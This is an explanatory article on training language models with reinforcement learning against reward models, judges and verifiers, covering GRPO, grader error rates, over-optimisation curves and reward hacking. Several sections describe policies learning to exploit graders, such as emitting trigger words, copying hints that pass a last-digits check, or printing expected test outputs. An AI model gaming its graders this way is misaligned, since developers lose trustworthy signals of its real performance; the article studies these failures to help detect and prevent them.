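# Can Graders Keep Pace with the Models They Train? Reward Models, Judges and Checkers in Reinforcement Learning

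## Training a model against a grader

Reinforcement learning scores a system's behaviour and updates the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to write from a large body of text. The model being trained is called the policy, and it produces an output in response to a prompt. The grader then assigns the output a score, called the reward. The grader may be another language model, a scoring model built from people's preferences, or a program that runs tests. The policy changes at every training step, but the grader often stays the same, in which case it is called a frozen grader.

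*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the policy overtook its grader. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems in the style of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. A smaller frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, supplied the reward. On its own, the smaller model solved 65.64% of the training problems and 66.70% of the validation problems. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it. After that, without further help for the grader, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

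How much a policy can still learn from a grader it has overtaken matters in practice because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, a developer may well use its previous generation of models to grade the next one.

### One training step

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes this in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the whole response is a trajectory of these choices. The policy is the language model itself, which gives every possible next token a probability.

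Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary training algorithm. A common published one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One step of GRPO works as follows.

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, draws eight at a time from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.
2. The policy writes a group of outputs for each prompt. Sampling is random, so the outputs differ. Wang takes 8 per prompt; *DeepSeekMath* took 64.
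3. The grader gives each output a reward, $r_1, \dots, r_G$ for a group of size $G$.
4. The trainer turns each reward into an advantage, which expresses how good the output was compared with the others in its group.
5. An update to the policy's parameters makes the tokens of above-average outputs more likely and those of below-average outputs less likely.

The advantage of output $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

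$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a grader accepts six of eight outputs (reward 1) and rejects two (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted output gets an advantage of +0.58 and each rejected output gets −1.73. If one of the accepted outputs is wrong, it still gets +0.58, because the advantage is calculated only from the grader's rewards.

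When all eight outputs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. When nearly all the rewards are the same, the division gives the odd one out a large weight, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the method's biases. For example, a single accepted output among eight gets an advantage of +2.65, whether or not it deserved acceptance.

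In the basic version of GRPO every token in an output receives the advantage of the whole output. A solution that goes wrong in its last line therefore has its sound opening lines pushed down along with the slip. For each token the method then computes $\rho$, the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

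averaged over tokens and outputs. The clipping keeps $\rho$ within a narrow band around 1. Once a well-rewarded token has become more likely by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, pushing it further earns nothing more from this batch.

The loop then repeats, with the updated policy producing the next outputs. Wang runs it for 150 to 250 steps. The grader therefore keeps receiving outputs that were not available when it was built or tested, and *DeepSeekMath* warned that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy.

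### Kinds of grader

Developers train a **reward model** on preference data to score or compare outputs. In the classical method, which *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) summarises, people compare pairs of outputs and the model learns to give each output a single score. The fitting rule, Bradley–Terry, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first output. People would prefer a summary with a score of 1.3 to one with a score of 0.4 in about 71% of comparisons.

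A **judge** is a language model that reads an output and gives a verdict or score in text. In the Gemini experiment, the judge reads the question and the policy's visible solution, without an answer key, and names a winner, which should be the policy if its final answer is right and an absent opponent if it is wrong. The reward is the average of eight sampled verdicts, so six in the policy's favour give a reward of 0.75. Wang asks the judge a yes-or-no question and bases the reward on how much more weight the judge gives to "Yes" than to "No". Training on a judge's rewards is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

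A **verifier** is a grader that checks whether an output is correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a verifier as comparing the response with a known solution or running its code against tests. For example, a very simple verifier might check whether the number 41 appears at the end of a solution because 41 is the answer in the answer key.

A **checker** is a program that grades output by fixed rules. Examples include compilers, test runners, simulators and proof assistants (which confirm each step of a formal proof). *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses a checker to grade programs in Dafny, a language whose tools can prove that a program meets its written specification. The reward depends on how far the policy's program gets through the build and the proof.

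The terms overlap because "verifier" refers to a role, while "judge" and "checker" refer to the kinds of things that fill it. Wang's judge and a test runner both act as verifiers. The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) is also used loosely. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reserves it for rewards from answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests, in contrast to a learned reward model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* also includes rewards from a language model that decides whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. The narrower sense, in which a rule or program checks the output, is more useful for examining what a learned grader can get wrong.

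### Proxy reward, gold reward and the two errors

The proxy reward is the score used in training. To check whether training helped, researchers hold back a second score that they trust more, called the gold reward. In the Gemini experiment, the proxy reward is the share of the judge's votes, and the gold reward is whether the answer matches a reference answer that the researchers kept out of training.

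Most tasks have no reference answer, and human labels cost too much to collect at every step of a run. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) addressed this with a method that later work has copied. It used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained the policy against a small model and could check the gold model's score at any point. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applies the same method to creative writing, with judges in place of scalar reward models. Its gold evaluator has 32 billion parameters and learned from readers' votes on Reddit stories. The method's weakness is that "gold" means only "more trusted", and the 2026 paper states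 that its evaluator is not an independently established measure of how good people would find the writing.

A grader that accepts or rejects outputs can err in two ways. A false positive is a wrong output that the grader accepts. Wang gives an example from training in which a solution to a problem about children drawing pictures sets up every step correctly but adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41, and a judge with 7 billion parameters accepts it. A false negative is a correct output that the grader rejects. Suppose a rule takes the last number in the text as the answer. If a correct solution ends "41 pictures, which is 36 more than Randy drew", the rule would take 36 as the answer and reject the solution.

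A judge's instructions can cause such errors. In the Gemini experiment, the judge is instructed to reject any solution that cites an advanced theorem without proving it, which is a sensible guard against invented theorems. But the gold reward depends only on the final answer, so rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer by citing a real theorem without proof counts as a false negative.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise real quality, or that lower it. Suppose a grader never rejects a correct output. At first it accepts 70 outputs in 100, of which 60 are right and 10 are wrong. Later in training it accepts 85, of which 55 are right and 30 are wrong. The average reward has risen from 0.70 to 0.85, but the policy solves fewer problems than before. Without a gold score to show the drop, the run looks like a success. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* treats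 rising reward with falling correctness as the signature of reward hacking.

Even a checker's reward is a proxy. The Dafny paper warns that its reward curve measures how well the policy satisfies the build-and-proof pipeline, which may not mean progress on the original programming task.

### How far the policy has moved

The usual measure of change in a policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. For a prompt $x$, with $\pi$ the trained policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting one, it is

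$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is the average, over outputs sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. If the starting policy gave a certain answer one time in ten and the trained policy always gives it, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the policy hasn't changed, the divergence is zero.

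Many recipes subtract a multiple $\beta$ of this divergence from what the policy maximises. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, explains that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. In practice, the trainer estimates the penalty for each token from the difference between the two policies' log-probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04 and put the penalty in the training objective instead of the reward, while Wang used no penalty.

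The divergence can also be calculated for methods that don't change the policy's parameters. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy generates $n$ outputs and the grader picks the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues give the divergence for this method as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 nats for the best of 16. They also caution against treating divergence as the amount of optimisation. A policy can drift in ways that add divergence without changing the proxy or gold score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence.

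### Three senses of outgrowing

People who say that a policy has outgrown its grader may mean that it has more parameters than the grader, that it solves the task better than the grader would, or that it now produces outputs unlike those the grader judged accurately. Papers switch between these meanings, although one can be true without the others.

Parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model, is the easiest measure to establish but the least informative about a particular task. In one of Wang's pairings, the policy has 1.5 billion parameters and the judge, from a newer family of models, has 0.6 billion. Yet the two were about equally able before training. On 200 held-out problems, the policy solved 61% and the judge 58.5%, a difference of five problems.

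A model's ability can also change while its size stays fixed, as happened in the Gemini experiment. The policy had more latent capability than its judge from the start, but it began slightly behind on these problems and overtook the judge through training. This comparison shows how well the two models solve problems, but not how well the judge grades solutions. A model may catch an error in someone else's solution to a problem it failed, or accept a fluently written mistake on a problem it can solve.

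In the third sense, a policy outgrows its grader when its outputs no longer resemble those on which the grader's accuracy was measured. Raychev and colleagues trained their judges on pairs of stories written by people, then had them grade new stories from a policy that kept changing. They note that their gold evaluator's agreement with the labels on a fixed set of stories does not establish that its preferences are reliable on what the policy writes later. This holds even when a judge with 14 billion parameters grades a policy with 4 billion, so a policy can outgrow a larger grader in this way, and probably one that would write better stories itself. It also seems possible for a policy to improve without outgrowing its judge in this sense. It may solve more problems by making fewer slips, in solutions of the same form as those the judge has always marked accurately.

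KL divergence from the starting policy is sometimes a fair stand-in for distance in this third sense. For example, Wang calibrated the judges' scores on samples from the starting policies, so distance from the start is also distance from the outputs used for calibration. KL divergence works less well in the story-writing experiments, where the judges learned from human writing. The policy is a language model, so its stories may already be unlike the judges' training data at step zero, when the divergence is zero.

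The first two comparisons are uninformative for a checker. A test runner has no parameters and solves no problems, so any policy exceeds it on both. The third comparison still applies, because tests that are adequate for the programs people usually write may not catch a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected results.

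## How a grader's errors change what the policy learns

A policy can learn a good deal from a grader that makes many mistakes, provided the mistakes are random. Far fewer mistakes can still ruin the policy if they all favour one kind of wrong output, because training makes that kind more common.

### Random error

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call a grader's error random when the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the output is correct. Such a grader has a fixed true positive rate (TPR, the share of correct outputs that it accepts) and a fixed false positive rate (FPR, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts). If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, these rates are also the average rewards of correct and wrong outputs. The gap between them is

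$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often.

The share of rewarded outputs that are wrong is a poor guide to what the policy learns. Suppose 10 of a policy's 100 outputs are correct, and the grader accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 10% of the wrong ones. It then rewards 9 of the 10 correct outputs and 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so half of the rewarded outputs are wrong. But if GRPO treats the 100 outputs as one group, each accepted output gets an advantage of +2.13 and each rejected one −0.47. The average advantage is +1.87 for a correct output and −0.21 for a wrong one, so the update favours correct outputs. The share of rewarded outputs that are wrong also falls as the policy improves, to one in ten once half of the policy's outputs are correct.

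Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for the share of wrong outputs, $p$, on a given prompt:

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything apart from $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction of learning. When $J$ is positive, the share of wrong outputs shrinks towards zero. When $J$ is zero the policy drifts, and when $J$ is negative wrong outputs come to dominate. As long as $J$ stays positive, the grader's errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a grader with $J = 0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

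False negatives also slow learning late in training. If the grader never rejects a correct output, the rewards become almost uniform as the policy nears perfection, and dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges the remaining corrections. The wrong share then falls in proportion to $1/t^2$. If the grader sometimes rejects correct outputs, the standard deviation stays well above zero and the wrong share falls only as $1/t$. The equation predicts no improvement at $p = 1$, because the reward can't make correct outputs more common if the policy never produces any.

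Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by corrupting the rewards of Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, as it learned to write Python. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. Other experiments match the theory less closely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a run in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions. The same model reached 75.85% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, collapsed when 30% were flipped, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning.

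The claim that grader errors don't change where the policy ends up also assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty. With a penalty, the end point depends on $J$. With a fixed training budget, errors that slow learning leave the policy worse when training stops, and the kind of error matters too. In the Python experiments at $J = 0.3$, runs scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

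### When one kind of wrong output scores best

Real graders rarely treat all wrong outputs alike. A judge may catch most arithmetic slips but accept nearly every solution that cites an impressive theorem. Egashira and colleagues call an error systematic when it depends on the prompt and the output in this way. The policy may learn to trigger or avoid such errors, so the error rates can change during training even though the grader stays the same.

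A toy model makes the consequence visible. Rad and colleagues show that, if a KL penalty holds each step close to the policy before it, the step multiplies the share of every type of output by the exponential of its advantage and then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. Suppose each type's average reward $r_i$ stays constant. Subtracting the group mean affects all types equally, so after an amount of training $t$

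$$\text{share}_i(t) \propto \text{share}_i(0)\, e^{r_i t}$$

A hypothetical policy produces three types of output. Correct outputs have an initial share of 0.500 and an average reward of 0.90. Ordinary wrong outputs have a share of 0.499 and a reward of 0.10. Persuasive wrong outputs have a share of only 0.001 but a reward of 0.95.

| $t$ | Correct outputs | FPR on current wrong outputs | $J$ on current outputs | Mean reward |
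|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.501 |
| 5 | 98.0% | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.886 |
| 10.6 | 99.6% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.900 |
| 60 | 96.1% | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.902 |
| 124 | 50% | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.925 |
| 200 | 2% | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.949 |

At first, training appears to succeed. Ordinary wrong outputs vanish and accuracy peaks near 99.6%. Meanwhile, the persuasive type grows slightly faster than the correct one, and by $t \approx 124$ it makes up half of the policy's outputs. The mean reward never falls, because in this model its rate of increase equals the variance of the rewards, which cannot be negative.

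Accuracy peaks exactly when $J$, measured on the policy's current outputs, reaches zero. The threshold for random error therefore still holds at each moment, as Rad and colleagues note when they allow the error rates to drift. A measurement taken before training is misleading, because the starting value of 0.80 comes almost entirely from ordinary wrong outputs, which soon disappear. Making the persuasive type ten times rarer at the start would only delay the point at which accuracy reaches one half, from $t = 124$ to about $t = 170$. A reward of 0.85 instead of 0.95 would have kept the persuasive type from ever catching up.

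Egashira and colleagues produced both benign and harmful versions of this in real training runs. They used decimal addition and subtraction problems, whose true answers they could compute, and planted errors in the grader. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. For example, when the grader wrongly rejected a common answer format, the policy dropped that format and then learned normally.

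False positives did more damage. In one set of runs, the grader accepted any output that contained the word "Certainly". The policy learned to open with that word but still did mostly correct arithmetic, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with clean rewards. When the trigger word was "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code and invent the result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Accuracy fell further with "python" because the made-up code replaced the solution. A policy that opens with "Certainly" can still solve the problem correctly, although training no longer rewards correct solutions more than wrong ones.

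The "python" runs also show that a policy can learn to favor a wrong output even when it scores no higher than a correct one, since both earned 1. Attempting the sum earns that reward only when the attempt succeeds, while writing the trigger always earns it. The trigger therefore has a greater advantage on harder problems. Consistent with this, Gupta and Joshi find that policies tamper with their graders most readily when legitimate reward is scarce. A stronger policy can collect more legitimate reward, but it is also more likely to find the trigger.

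In these experiments, how far accuracy fell could be predicted from how often the trigger appeared before training and the average advantage of outputs that contained it. A trigger that worked only half the time did no lasting harm. The overall error rate was a much weaker predictor. A grader that accepted wrong answers on one side of the true answer could cause collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so accepted strictly more wrong answers, caused only a plateau. Presumably the policy trained on the one-sided grader learned to shift its answers to the accepted side.

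### Reward rising while correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyses systematic false positives more generally. It assumes a fixed verifier that either accepts or rejects an output and never rejects a correct one. It replaces sampled training steps with exact gradient flow, in which the policy moves continuously in the direction that raises average reward fastest. The paper calls a false positive a "hack".

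Let $p$ now stand for the probability of acceptance (and so the average reward), and $q$ for the share of accepted outputs that are hacks. The probability of a correct output is $p(1-q)$, and it changes at the rate

$$(1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q$$

Rising acceptance adds correct outputs at rate $(1-q)\,\dot p$, while a growing share of hacks removes them at rate $p\,\dot q$. By Proposition 3.1, training passes through two points between which reward rises and correctness falls if and only if $p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$ at some moment. In the earlier case, acceptance rose from 70 outputs in 100 to 85 while correct ones fell from 60 to 55. If the hacked share had stayed the same, correct outputs would have risen to about 73, so the shift towards hacks removed about 18.

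Two effects determine whether hacks become a larger share of accepted outputs. The first, which the paper calls hack bias, is that hacks contribute to the gradient in proportion to that share, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. The second, leakage, arises because correct outputs and hacks depend on the same parameters. A change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones may favour hacks even more, or it may work against them. In the simplest case, with one adjustable parameter each for correct outputs, hacks and rejected outputs, the two effects balance when hacks make up half of the accepted outputs. In the paper's simulations, reward and correctness rose together when hacks started at 10%. When they started at 30%, correctness improved but eventually declined, even though hacks had started below half. From 50%, it declined throughout.

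The language-model test used Qwen2-0.5B and a task of replacing digits by given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning but the right last two digits, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint. Training began with fine-tuning on a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers that the verifier would reject, followed by 20 rounds of GRPO. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the trained policy's answers, but only 2.2% of all its answers were correct.

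The threshold for random error would not have predicted this collapse. If the fine-tuned model reproduced the mix, the verifier at first accepted every correct answer and 30 of every 70 wrong ones, which gives $J \approx 0.57$. Random errors at that level would only have slowed learning. $J$ was still slightly above zero at the end, because it cannot be negative when a verifier has no false negatives. Rad and colleagues' version assumes that all wrong outputs are equally likely to be accepted, but here hacks always passed and other wrong answers never did. The toy model would not have predicted the collapse either, since it would have left correct answers and hacks, which earned equal rewards, at equal shares. A positive $J$ is therefore a reliable sign only while accepted errors stay random.

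The researchers planted this shortcut, so the test doesn't show how common such collapses are. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained policies against ordinary test suites with gaps in them. The errors those suites accepted persisted but did not multiply, although close to half of the wrongly granted reward went to real bugs.

No developer or monitor can tell from the training record alone which of these situations applies. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the prompts, outputs, rewards and gradients would be identical whether the accepted outputs were all correct or partly hacks. Labels from outside the record can distinguish the two cases. The researchers audited accepted answers for true correctness and added a push away from the hacks they found, adjusted so that it did not slow the growth in acceptance. The policy reached 97.2% correct when every accepted answer was audited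 and 95.2% when a quarter were.

### Accurate graders that barely separate outputs

A grader can also slow training without making any mistakes. In the toy model, reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards, and by the peak that variance has dropped to about a thousandth of its starting value. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the same effect in reward models. They measure a reward model's accuracy by how many pairs of outputs it ranks in the right order, regardless of how far apart the scores are. A model that scores a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.50 is as accurate as one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1, but the policy learns far more slowly from it.

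Their central theorem gives a minimum time for improving the true reward by a given amount. This minimum scales as the inverse cube root of the reward variance across outputs that the policy is likely to produce, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times longer. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow to train against. A very inaccurate one can be fast if it scores one good output well above everything else.

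In the experiments, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained against several reward models, with a stronger reward model as the gold standard. One grader ranked outputs exactly as the gold model did but gave them scores that were closer together. It improved the policy much more slowly than graders that ranked only about 59% to 66% of the policy's own output pairs correctly. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the less accurate graders even beat training on the gold reward. With longer training, however, the gold score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, a pattern that over-optimisation experiments show in detail. A wide spread of scores is not enough by itself, because the grader with the widest spread in a second set of experiments produced the largest gain in proxy reward but was too inaccurate to produce a matching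 gain in gold reward.

If a grader compressed all the scores in a group by the same factor, GRPO would undo this by dividing by the group's standard deviation. The theorems cover policy gradient without that division, so the problem is probably smaller than they imply for GRPO with finely graded scores. But the division cannot help when all the scores in a group are equal.

Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model depends on the policy. A grader may give widely different scores to one policy's outputs and nearly equal scores to another's. This suggests that a policy can outgrow its grader in a less noticeable way than reward hacking. The grader could still rank outputs correctly but score them too similarly for the policy to learn much.

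### Gains that owe little to the grader

A policy may also improve under a grader that carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on randomly assigned rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. The theory predicts aimless drift in this case, because a random reward has $J = 0$.

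Shao and colleagues point to the clipping in GRPO. Suppose the clip limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 0.05 reaches the upper limit at 0.06. Beyond that, a positive advantage no longer raises its probability, but a negative one still lowers it. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never rise by 20%, so the upper limit never affects it. Random rewards thus tend to strengthen whatever the model already favours. This model already favoured reasoning in code, which rose from about 65% of its answers to over 90% under spurious rewards, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary on the paper. Answers that used code were also more often correct.

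Others suspect that the model had seen the test. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.60% of the problems from memory, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.80%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise attributes the improvement to memorised answers that training brings out. Another explanation is that the improvement comes from the model's strength and that the clipping effect is too small to matter. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the starting model clearly makes a large difference. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the prompt matters too. When the researchers trained a model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, putting an instruction to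 solve a math problem before the strings sharply changed the outcome.

This complicates any claim that a weak grader has trained a stronger policy, since the policy may have supplied much of the improvement itself. The risk is widespread, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy use a Qwen model. A control run with a random grader can help estimate how much of the improvement depends on the grader. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) rewarded a small Qwen policy for writing text that a second model found predictable. With the best choice of second model, judges preferred the trained policy to the original in 70.0% of comparisons. With a second model that had random parameters, they still preferred it in 55.8%. The random grader could therefore account for almost 6 of the 20 points by which the trained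 policy beat an even split.

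## How far a fixed reward model can be optimised against

A policy's real quality can fall while its reward keeps rising, so a developer needs to know how far they can optimise against a given reward model. Gao and colleagues made the first extensive measurements of this in 2022, and later work still builds on their curves.

### The over-optimisation curves

The policies and reward models in these experiments came from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of outputs from the starting policy, always marking the output with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning was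 done without a KL penalty, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method GRPO is based on.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes the divergence grows with the square of the change, so $d$ behaves more like a distance. The gain in gold score followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

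The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how quickly they diminish. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Under best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. Because $\beta$ is in the exponent here, a modest improvement in the reward model can move the peak a long way. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the KL at the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and the gain at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79.

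Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the origin, so it can't be right for very small changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fits this formula to methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The formula fits well, but so does a quadratic in $d$, so the rise and fall are better established than the logarithm.

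Larger reward models did better under both methods. For best-of-$n$, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, so a larger reward model helped only through a smaller $\beta$, which made the peak later and higher.

More data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but the coefficients did not follow as clean a trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, but training for four passes over the same ones didn't. Surprisingly, larger reward models did not get past the threshold with much less data than small ones. According to a footnote, this threshold result contradicts some other internal findings at OpenAI.

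The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 outputs, a proxy with 12 million parameters gave its highest score to "A sponge". Out of 100, it preferred a passage about a tornado, which the gold model scored below the starting policy's average. Out of 30,000, it preferred a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than "A sponge".

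### Why the gold score falls

Some disappointment is unavoidable when a policy optimises a noisy score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Outputs with high proxy scores will tend to be good, but they will also tend to have lucky noise. The expected gain in gold score is then a fixed fraction of the gain in proxy score:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

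If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real, so the policy improves less than the proxy score suggests but never gets worse. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart and associate it with the $\alpha$ term. The name refers to the economist Charles Goodhart and the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Noise of this kind can't explain a falling gold score. Gao and colleagues expect most of the decline, and so most of $\beta$, to come from outputs unlike the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to score length highly. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where this helps. Checking the reward model on the starting policy's outputs would not reveal this problem, just as the initial error rate in the toy model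 gave little warning of the persuasive wrong outputs.

KL divergence is a poor guide to how close a policy is to this point, unless the optimisation method stays the same. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same proxy score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculated the highest reward any policy could reach at a given KL. On safety and summarisation tasks, best-of-$n$ came close to that limit, while PPO and GRPO fell well short. A KL limit that suits best-of-$n$ may therefore stop reinforcement learning too early.

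Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and did not improve the gold score reached at any given KL divergence. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Larger policies against the same reward model

If stronger policies are better at finding a grader's flaws, their gold scores should peak after less optimisation. Gao and colleagues tested this by optimising policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a reward model of 12 million parameters. The policies were 100 and 500 times its size.

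The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less before its peak. But the two policies peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model more, even though it performed better overall. It also moved away from its starting point more slowly, with a lower KL after the same number of training steps. The researchers saw similar results when they repeated the reinforcement learning runs with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

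Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to peak earlier. One explanation they offer for why it didn't is that reinforcement learning mainly reweights what the starting policy already produces, and a larger policy starts with a better model of the human demonstrations. They stress that they tried only two policy sizes. They also did not think their models were capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that are.

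Later experiments support the finding that larger policies gain less. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies against a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model and tested them on mathematics, coding and science questions. The average gain fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. This could mean that the reward model is less useful to a stronger policy, or just that a policy with a higher starting score has less room to improve.

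The evidence on when the peak comes is less consistent. Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies reached their gold peak earlier when trained with judges that reason before giving a verdict. But Rafailov and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised sooner than models of 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion. In the methods they studied, however, the policy also serves as an implicit reward model, so the smallest policy also had the weakest grader.

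### How much data a KL budget needs

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response has a probability $p$ of being relevant to a given prompt. The starting policy chooses among the relevant responses without any information about their rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The trained policy can use $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses, but it must stay within a KL budget of $K$. Its average gain $\Delta$ then satisfies

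$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

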